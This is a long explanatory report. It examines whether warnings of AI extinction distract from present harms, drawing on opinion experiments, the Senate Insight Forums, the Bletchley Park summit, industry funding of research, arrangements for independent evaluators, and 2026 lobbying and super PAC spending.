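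Their views about AI replacing human workers stayed about the same. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data fit no change about seven times as well as a change. Participants also ranked how responsible the user, the developer or business deploying the system, and the AI system itself were when the system caused harm. For the responsibility assigned to developers, the data fit no change about three times as well as a change, although critics such as Myers West fear that talk of future catastrophe lets companies postpone accountability. The result for blaming the AI system itself was inconclusive.

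This evidence is weaker than Hoes and Gilardi's because Hou and colleagues had no group that answered the questions twice without reading anything alarming or informative in between. They also asked different questions about responsibility and safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence in testing.

### Whether fear weakens support for rules

Critics also argue that warnings of extinction weaken the case for binding rules, so experiments should measure support for regulation as well as concern about harm. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second study, but their article concentrates on ratings of harm.

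*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a survey of 1,200 Americans, conducted for an Oxford master's dissertation, that tested messages with different emotional appeals. Fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Convincing people that rules could work seemed to matter even more than fear in building support for regulation. If so, an executive who describes a terrible danger and says nobody can stop it may win less support for regulation than one who describes the same danger and a workable law.

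Better-documented evidence comes from an experiment on a present harm. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's energy use. The text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, where the control group averaged about 42. It also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. So worry about a present harm spread to AI's broader effects instead of displacing other worries, but this result doesn't show whether worry about extinction would also spread to present harms.

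Brodeur and colleagues also varied the speaker, attributing half the texts to a scientist and half to a journalist. This made almost no difference to what people believed or which policies they supported, which is weak evidence against the idea that a speaker's status makes a message persuasive. But neither speaker was a technology executive, and the texts were about electricity. Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by attributing the same extinction warning to a chief executive, a professor and a campaigner, then asking participants what government should do and whom it should consult.

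The wording of a proposal may matter more than who makes it. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question framed it. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, one of the remedies most closely tied to catastrophic risk. The questions also described somewhat different policies, so the 19-point gap is not due to framing alone.

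Wei's interviewees had heard companies invoke the AI race with China, and the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* argues that industry uses it to resist antitrust and privacy rules. There is little evidence that this framing persuades voters. In an early experiment, published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about competition with China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages hardly changed people's preferences, but a warning about the risks of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

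More recent polling is consistent with this. In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. The survey was a forced-choice poll, not an experiment, and voters might answer differently after a month of advertisements about China. Still, if the argument about racing China has held back regulation, it has probably done so by persuading officials rather than the public. Evidence about the public therefore can't settle how talk of extinction affects officials.

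### Seven thousand emails

Few legislators answer online surveys, so researchers have had to study them in other ways. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to send emails about AI to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The emails came in six versions. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only background about the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI as an issue of technological competition or ethics.

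One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar, and the researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control email and expert information raised it by 28%, but Schiff and Schiff considered the difference too small to call either approach better. Both increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The ethical emails did as well as the competitive ones, and this was true regardless of party, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff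 and Schiff, 2024). Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

A message about AI evidently doesn't need to be technical to get a legislator's attention, since the story of one wrongly arrested man worked about as well as a fact sheet. This is encouraging for people who campaign against present harms. It also counts against any version of the charge that assumes only technical knowledge gives people access to legislators.

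The experiment doesn't show that authority is unnecessary. Every email came from the same think tank, so only the message varied, not the sender's standing. An office might open a story from a respected institute and delete the same story from an unknown group. The experiment also didn't test whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms. It took place a year before ChatGPT was released, none of the reported themes was extinction, and each office received only one version of the email, so no office had to divide its attention between warnings about different dangers.

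Clicking a link is also a very small commitment. An aide may click, register for the webinar and forget about it without ever mentioning AI policy to the legislator.

### Attention over time

Officials could lose interest in present harms even if public concern holds steady, and there is some evidence that officials don't follow the public on AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 from members of Congress. Schiff sorted the tweets by whether they presented AI in terms of innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether changes in public discussion predicted later changes in congressional discussion.

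When the public tweeted more about AI in general or about innovation, Congress later did too, but the same was not true of ethics. Ethics appeared in 413 of Congress's tweets, almost as many as innovation (417) and more than twice as many as competition (187), but Congress didn't seem to be following the public on it. Schiff cautions that the method can only suggest cause and effect, and tweeting about an issue takes little effort. But if the pattern still holds, we can't infer much about what Congress will do from the finding that extinction headlines leave the public as worried as ever about bias.

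The study ends more than three years before the 2023 warnings, so it can serve only as a baseline. Researchers could extend it to test for displacement by checking whether bursts of congressional attention to extinction predict a later fall in attention to discrimination or surveillance.

Trippenbach and colleagues have evidence from after the warnings, though only about the public. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported a present harm, suicides linked to AI chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. So few people searched for "AI extinction" that the subject can't have displaced much of the public's searching. But two search phrases are a crude measure, and officials and journalists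 may learn about extinction risk without typing those words.

ChatGPT complicates any study of attention over time, including Kayser-Bril's comparison of official documents. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and finds that ChatGPT more simply explains one of them, the growth of interest and investment in AI. If hearings on facial recognition became rarer in 2023, talk of extinction might have distracted legislators, but they might equally have been busy with other chatbot issues, such as students using them for homework.

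### How to test the effect on officials

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals. It notes that the results do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are what the critics complain about.

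In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments to measure how staff briefings affect legislators' positions on policy proposals. Researchers could adapt this method by randomly assigning legislative offices to be offered a briefing on extinction, on present harms, on both, or on a subject unrelated to AI. They could also vary whether a company executive, a professor or a campaigner gives the briefing on extinction. If the critics are right, legislators who hear about extinction should later do less about present harms than those who hear about the unrelated subject, and the effect should be greatest when the speaker is an executive.

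The researchers would then follow the offices for at least two years, recording the bills and amendments they sponsor, their votes, the witnesses they invite, and the money they seek for enforcement. Much of this information is public. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study, ending in 2022, that identified 181 state bills on AI and matched them to individual legislators' votes. To track attention between votes, researchers could adapt the method of *Bottom Up?*, which used software to sort more than 122 million tweets from state and national political figures.

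Experiments should compare the amount of work legislators do on present harms after a warning about extinction with the amount similar legislators do without one. The share of AI bills that address present harms can be misleading. Suppose a legislature considers ten AI bills one year, eight of them about discrimination, and 30 the next year, again with eight about discrimination. A critic could present the fall from 80% to 27% as proof of distraction, even though the number of discrimination bills is unchanged.

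Some clauses, such as audit requirements, would count toward both kinds of harm, so readers who don't know which briefing a bill's sponsor heard should record whom the bill protects, from what, and whether each duty is binding. Calo's prediction would gain strong support if legislators often replaced binding duties with voluntary pledges after one kind of briefing but rarely after the others.

The main practical difficulty is that legislators talk to each other. Zelizer also studied how they take cues from colleagues. What legislators heard in a frightening briefing could soon reach members assigned to a different one, which would make the groups more alike and hide a real effect. Researchers could avoid this by giving everyone in a state legislature the same briefing, but with only 50 states, the effect would have to be large to stand out from the ordinary differences between them.

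## Who is treated as an expert

Nobody has run that experiment on legislators, but governments keep lists of whom they invite, and researchers disclose their funders. These records help test Ryan Calo's claim that treating AI as an existential threat raises the status of the people closest to it. Many of the people invited come from AI companies, which also fund some of the most influential research. But most of the companies' measured advantages predate the 2023 warnings, and companies have been at least as prominent when the subject was not catastrophe.

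### Nine closed meetings in the Senate

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and announced a series of private "Insight Forums". *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records who attended each one. The first, on September 13, brought 22 guests before more than 65 senators, who could not ask questions. About 60% of the guests were prominent figures from technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that the companies could lobby Congress with nobody there to push back. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the hosts, replied that the senators would hear a range of views.

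The later forums were more mixed. After six of them, 44 of the 108 guests had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. The forum on the workforce had more union leaders than company representatives. The senators had heard 165 guests by December, according to Fortune (2023).

The eighth forum is the most useful for testing Calo's claim because its subject was "doomsday scenarios". Seven of its 17 guests (41%) came from companies or investment firms, the same as industry's share of the first six forums. Only two, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, worked for frontier developers. The other guests included Bengio, Russell, a union official and the head of Data & Society, a research group that studies technology's social effects. At the national security forum on the same day, about half the guests came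 from companies or their trade association, and Miller called it perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Schumer mentioned China eight times in his opening remarks there, which ran to about 450 words.

Schumer began the doomsday forum by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Russell said afterward that several people had answered zero and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. If so, most of the industry guests were claiming authority by reassuring senators, like the executives Wei's interviewees described. The guests also discussed whether alarm about AI was a bid for regulatory capture. Some of them told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea, but the group included Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not neutral on the question.

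In May 2024 Schumer and his three co-hosts published a "roadmap" that proposed $32 billion for AI research and development and suggested regulatory topics for committees to consider. Within a week, AI Now and 12 other groups responded with a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It lists 206 sources on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and worse jobs. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that helped write the report, counted 53 organizations and advocates behind its release.

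The shadow report puts the technology industry's share of forum participants at 41%. The figure matches Miller's count after six forums, so it may leave out the last three, and Miller counted participants from all industries, not just technology. The coalition's complaint, which does not depend on the percentage, is that unions and academics were present but marginal, and that the forums used up a year in which Congress could have voted on existing bills. Kak and Myers West said in a separate statement that a list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had attended, also worried about what the roadmap left out but hoped the forums had left senators better informed.

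Some of the shadow report's criticism is overstated. It says that the forum on "high impact" AI failed to include critics of police technology. But according to Miller, a labor leader at that forum replied to Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, by objecting that facial recognition had been used to watch workers and unmask protesters. Several people in the room also said that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time, which supports the coalition's broader point, because a guest list doesn't show how much each person spoke.

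The $32 billion is the part of the roadmap that most clearly benefits industry, and Miller describes industry guests asking for research money at the forums on innovation and national security. That looks like ordinary lobbying for subsidies, with China given as the reason.

### Bletchley Park

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, is a better case for the critics, because it was held out of fear of advanced AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list includes 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 industry guests, 27 governments and seven multilateral organizations, but no trade unions. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that 34 of the 40 industry guests were technology companies and that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about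 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had explained that the venue was small and the meeting had to be focused.

Two days before the AI summit opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter calling it a missed opportunity. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and AI Now among the signatories. They wrote that the summit focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones, which they did not dismiss.

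AI Now both signed the letter and attended the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), the institute's director told government leaders and executives that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She was one of three such voices at the summit table, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. A list of 46 academic and civil-society names is therefore a misleading guide to who spoke to the leaders. Twelve of the civil-society participants issued a joint statement (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*) in which they warned against "framing a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts on AI".

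The critics are right that the choice of subject largely determines who is treated as an expert. Only a handful of companies had built a frontier model, so a summit about the dangers of frontier models could hardly leave them out, while a summit about automated hiring could have done without most of them. But the subject also brought in nonprofits that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. If warnings give authority to everyone who studies the danger, some of that authority goes to people who want to restrain the companies.

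Determining whether companies gained from the focus on extinction requires a comparison with a process that was not about extinction, such as the European Commission's 2021 consultation on its proposed AI Act. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) gives a breakdown of the consultation's 303 responses.

| Process | Date | Share from business |
|---|---|---|
| EU consultation on the AI Act | 2021 | 52% of responses (28% companies, 24% business associations) |
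| First six Insight Forums | September to November 2023 | 41% of guests |
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | 33% of listed bodies, or 47% without governments and multilateral organizations |
| Insight Forum on doomsday scenarios | December 2023 | 41% of guests |

More than half of the responses to the 2021 consultation came from business, and 6% came from academic and research institutions. This was before any AI executive had signed a statement about extinction. The shares aren't strictly comparable with those for the other events, because anyone could respond to the consultation, whereas governments chose the events' guests.

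### Who pays for the research

A professor at a hearing or summit may also have financial ties to the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Among the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate school, 32 of those 33 had ties to the companies.

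The broad figure of 97% may be too high, because a single line on a CV was enough to show a tie, while ruling one out required a full record. Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little information to be classified, and if none of them had ties, the figure would fall to 65%. Companies were also funding AI research in general, and faculty who worked on AI of any kind were just as likely as the ethics researchers to have had direct funding (48 of 83, again 58%).

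Abdalla and Abdalla also found that ten of 17 opinion pieces (59%) on AI's social impact in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with past or present financial ties to these companies. Five years later, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gives what appears to be the same figure but applies it more broadly, to papers on ethics "in top AI journals".

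Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. They found it in fewer than 2% of papers before 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit bodies funded about five times as many papers as industry did. But 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies fund better work, choose researchers who were already successful, or supply equipment that makes a result possible.

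The figures near 10% and 58% are compatible because they measure different things. Gnewuch and Ruas measured the share of papers that disclosed company funding, while Abdalla and Abdalla measured the share of professors who had ever received it. A critic who wants a large number will use the second method, and a company that wants a small one will use the first.

All such counts can miss ties that researchers don't disclose. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) checked ties by hand in a neighboring field. Half of the prominent papers had discernible ties to industry, but only one in five disclosed them. After the researchers included the ties of reviewers and editors, only about one paper in five was likely to have been independent of industry throughout. If AI researchers disclose as little, counts based on acknowledgments miss many of their ties too.

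Companies also help pay for the meetings where people discuss AI's harms. Google sponsored FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two of those years. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Young and colleagues, who found that many of the organizers and participants also received salaries from technology companies.

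### Steering the questions without changing an answer

Funding can bias a body of research even if every paper in it is honest. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of the American tobacco industry's research council, which supported thousands of papers, many of them good science. The council preferred to fund work on the basic biology of cancer, or on other possible causes such as keeping pet birds, over work on the health effects of smoking, and scientists who wanted grants could see which proposals would succeed.

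In AI the same thing can happen through access. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 20% in the early 2000s to about 70%. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, quoted by Birhane and colleagues, wrote that technology companies "make the water in which AI research swims". A university team studying a leading model usually has to use one that a company owns, on terms the company sets.

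Suppose a company gives 20 university teams free use of its model to study how it answers questions, but gives nobody the records of how customers use it. All 20 teams publish careful, accurate papers. An official who reads them will learn about the model's answers but not whether landlords use it to turn away tenants, and may conclude that harm to tenants is not a serious problem. Peer review won't reveal the gap, because reviewers see only the papers that exist. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, suggest requiring ethics board approval, and perhaps registration of each study, which would show how much of the research companies attempt goes unpublished.

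This mechanism doesn't depend on talk of extinction. Abdalla and Abdalla were worried about fairness research because they thought company money had helped turn fairness into a mathematical problem with a technical solution. Their data end in 2020 and Gnewuch and Ruas's in 2022, so the May 2023 statement cannot explain either result.

### What reaches the regulators

Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm agencies with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested part of this theory on American AI policy, using comments that federal agencies had received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information related to AI. The researchers kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing copies from mass campaigns and very short comments, most of which came from individuals.

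The researchers then used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, and checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization, about four in a comment of typical length. Universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many, government bodies about twice as many, and trade associations two-thirds more. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and government documents far more often than their members did. Tran and colleagues suggest that associations and firms divide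 the work, with associations making the legal case and firms speaking from experience.

About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, so the paper's results don't support the statement in its discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research". Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own material, and those 38 included 13 civil-society groups and ten businesses. However, 64% of the business papers in that group had not yet been peer reviewed, which Tran and colleagues present only as a lead for further work.

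The researchers conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. But their finding is about citations, and the most valuable thing a company can give a regulator is often an unpublished fact, such as its model's failure rate on a test. A comment that reports such a fact may cite nothing. The researchers also left out extra attachments, where a company might put a technical report.

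Citing more evidence may not bring more influence. Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on final rules because many of these proceedings have not produced any, but they point to earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on federal rules. If companies influence rules with half as many citations, officials may be responding to who the companies are, which would fit the deference to status that came up in Wei's interviews.

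### Money from people who fear AI

Critics of the safety movement make a similar charge about philanthropy. In a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn the public about AI. The article discusses the Tarbell Center, among others, which pays for fellows to report on AI in newsrooms.

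In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was supporting AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy appears on the Bletchley guest list under academia and civil society, so someone counting guests by sector would treat it as a counterweight to industry.

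Horizon says it takes no policy positions and its funders do not choose or place its fellows. Tarbell says its funders have no say in what its journalists publish. Such rules can stop a donor from dictating a memo or an article, but they don't address the subtler effect Abdalla and Abdalla describe. An office with a free specialist in catastrophic risk and none in employment law will probably notice more about catastrophic risk, however independent the specialist is.

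If that argument holds for Google's grants, it also holds for Moskovitz's and for those of the foundations on the other side, which support AI Now and Birhane's laboratory. Goanta and colleagues were referring to both camps when they warned that visible voices "in industry and academia alike" could capture regulation while most language researchers stayed silent.

A donor's financial stake in Anthropic is another problem, because the donor could profit from rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors. But the donor's grantees might equally campaign for limits that Anthropic opposes. To show that the grants serve Anthropic's interests, a critic would have to find cases where the donor and Anthropic disagreed and the grantees sided with Anthropic.

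### Inspectors by invitation

At Bletchley, Kak asked whether the people who evaluate AI systems would have enough independence, access and legal protection. In the autumn of 2026, two companies gave partial answers. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

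OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is an improvement on a company's own account of its models. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice a problem that nobody thought to mention, and a company without a veto cannot simply suppress an unfavorable report. But a bank examiner has legal authority, and a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the visits. An AI company that dislikes its evaluators could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluators know it. The civil-society statement from Bletchley had asked for access "on terms that are established by regulators and researchers", but the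 companies negotiated these terms themselves.

The agreed scope of an evaluation matters at least as much as redaction, because readers can see a redaction and ask about it but can't tell which questions were left out of scope. None of the four organizations is a union or a civil-rights group. They are well placed to find out whether a model deceives its operators, but much less so to find out how it affects people whose job applications it processes. A law could fix some of these problems by letting a public agency choose the evaluators, set the minimum scope and settle disputes over redactions.

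### What company staff know

The obvious reply to these complaints is that people inside the companies often know the most. Tran and colleagues accept that regulated firms are often best placed to produce the technical expertise that regulators need. Only a developer's staff have watched a frontier model through training, and a government that refused to talk to them would write worse rules. Kaplan's seat at a forum on catastrophic risk can be explained without capture.

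But this knowledge covers only part of what legislators have to decide. At the forums, Bonnie Castillo, a nurse who led the largest American nurses' union, described how hospitals use algorithms to override nurses' judgment. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told senators that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, don't appear to work for anyone. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University disputed a claim within the companies' own specialty, that they cannot build their systems without enormous amounts of other people's data.

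Knowing how to build a system is also different from knowing how dangerous it will become. Russell complained that many guests at the doomsday forum denied there was any risk, yet nobody there claimed to know how to keep such systems under control. Bengio and the company representatives disagreed even though they could all read the same research. If insiders have evidence that outsiders haven't seen, such as a failed test, legislators can ask for it. Insiders' estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe deserve weight as one informed opinion among several, but in Starr's scheme the public still decides how much risk to accept.

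## What lobbying and election spending was used to ask for

Companies can also seek influence by hiring lobbyists or paying for election advertising, and American law requires them to disclose part of their spending on each. In 2026 the leading AI companies and their investors spent record sums. OpenAI's president and a group of investors funded a campaign for light national rules, while Anthropic helped fund one for stronger rules. Neither campaign relied mainly on warnings of extinction.

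### Lobbying in Washington

In 2023, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. That figure covers businesses of every kind, not only those that build AI. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI that year.

Lobbyists in the United States received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and they earned 38% more in the last quarter than a year earlier. Companies also disclose their own lobbying totals every three months.

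| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million in July to September 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | $3.6 million in July to September 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $1.6 million in January to March 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $1.9 million in July to September 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1 million in January to March 2026 |

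The spring figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and from the reform group Issue One. Alphabet's figure is doubtful. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian site digi.no that summarizes the Financial Times, puts Google's spending for the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million, which would leave only $1.2 million for the first quarter. The two figures may cover different parts of the company.

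Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The Albanian outlet 24 ore (2026) also shows a sharp rise but puts the three companies' total at nearly $6 million. POGO's figures also imply a higher total for the spring than the companies' own reports do, perhaps because POGO counts outside lobbying firms' fees differently.

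These totals cover all federal lobbying, and Meta's includes privacy, content moderation and digital taxes as well as AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) makes the same point about other large technology companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are easier to interpret because AI is their whole business. The subjects they reported in the spring included cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement, which are mostly ordinary concerns for a company that sells software and faces lawsuits.

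The forms also list subjects and bills without giving the company's position. A company that lists a safety bill may want to pass it, kill it or change one clause. A rise in spending doesn't show that a company is winning either, since a company with more to lose has more reason to hire lobbyists. POGO notes that the increase came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of them meant to reduce harm.

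### Two networks

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched the first large AI network in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

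Another network, Public First, followed a few months later to counter it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal gifts. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. However, the nonprofit can use that money to pay for policy work, which leaves more of its other donors' money to spend on candidates.

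Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the money had therefore come from other donors. The head of another advocacy group was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

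The main dispute between the networks is over federal preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Light regulation and fast development | Stronger safeguards |
| State AI laws | One national framework should override them | They should stand unless Congress passes stronger safeguards |
| Main public argument | America must not lose the AI race to China | AI threatens jobs, children and the environment |

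Leading the Future can reasonably argue that a startup selling in every state might have to follow fifty different laws, and that the cost would burden it more than Google. Whether preemption harms the public depends on what replaces the state laws. Public First could accept a strict national law, which Leading the Future presumably would not welcome. Molly White's campaign-finance tracker at Citation Needed describes Leading the Future's aim as a single framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. If that is right, preemption would remove protections against present harms as well as catastrophic ones.

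### The race for New York's 12th District

The networks spent the most on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores was a candidate. Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for large AI developers. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of campaign records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

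The candidate that Leading the Future opposed lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. But the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation, and the RAISE Act remained law.

The result is weak evidence of how much either side's money mattered. Crediting the $8.1 million with Bores's defeat would require showing that he would have won if neither network had spent anything, or that the attacks moved more voters away from him than a much larger sum moved toward him. Primary voters also had Lasher's record and the usual New York endorsements to consider.

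The attack may have been meant less to sway voters in one district than to deter legislators elsewhere. Sledge describes this strategy, which the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake super PAC developed in 2024. The PAC raises a very large fund and spends some of it to punish a few opponents, which warns the others. If the strategy worked in AI, state legislators should have withdrawn or softened their bills after June, especially in states where a sponsor hoped to run for Congress. Counting the sponsors who did so would be a better test of influence than totaling the advertising.

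The attack may also have helped the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against spending on the scale of Leading the Future's. Bores said that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both Bores and the organizers had an interest in saying so, but spending $8 million on a fight about a safety law was a poor way to keep such laws out of the news.

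### The November results

After New York, the networks became more cautious. By late October, when Sledge published his analysis, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

In competitive races, both networks backed candidates who lost.

| Race | What the network did | Result |
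|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
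| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost, as Public First wanted |

Most of these results come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, published the morning after the election. The higher figure for South Carolina comes from Stan. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2.1 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

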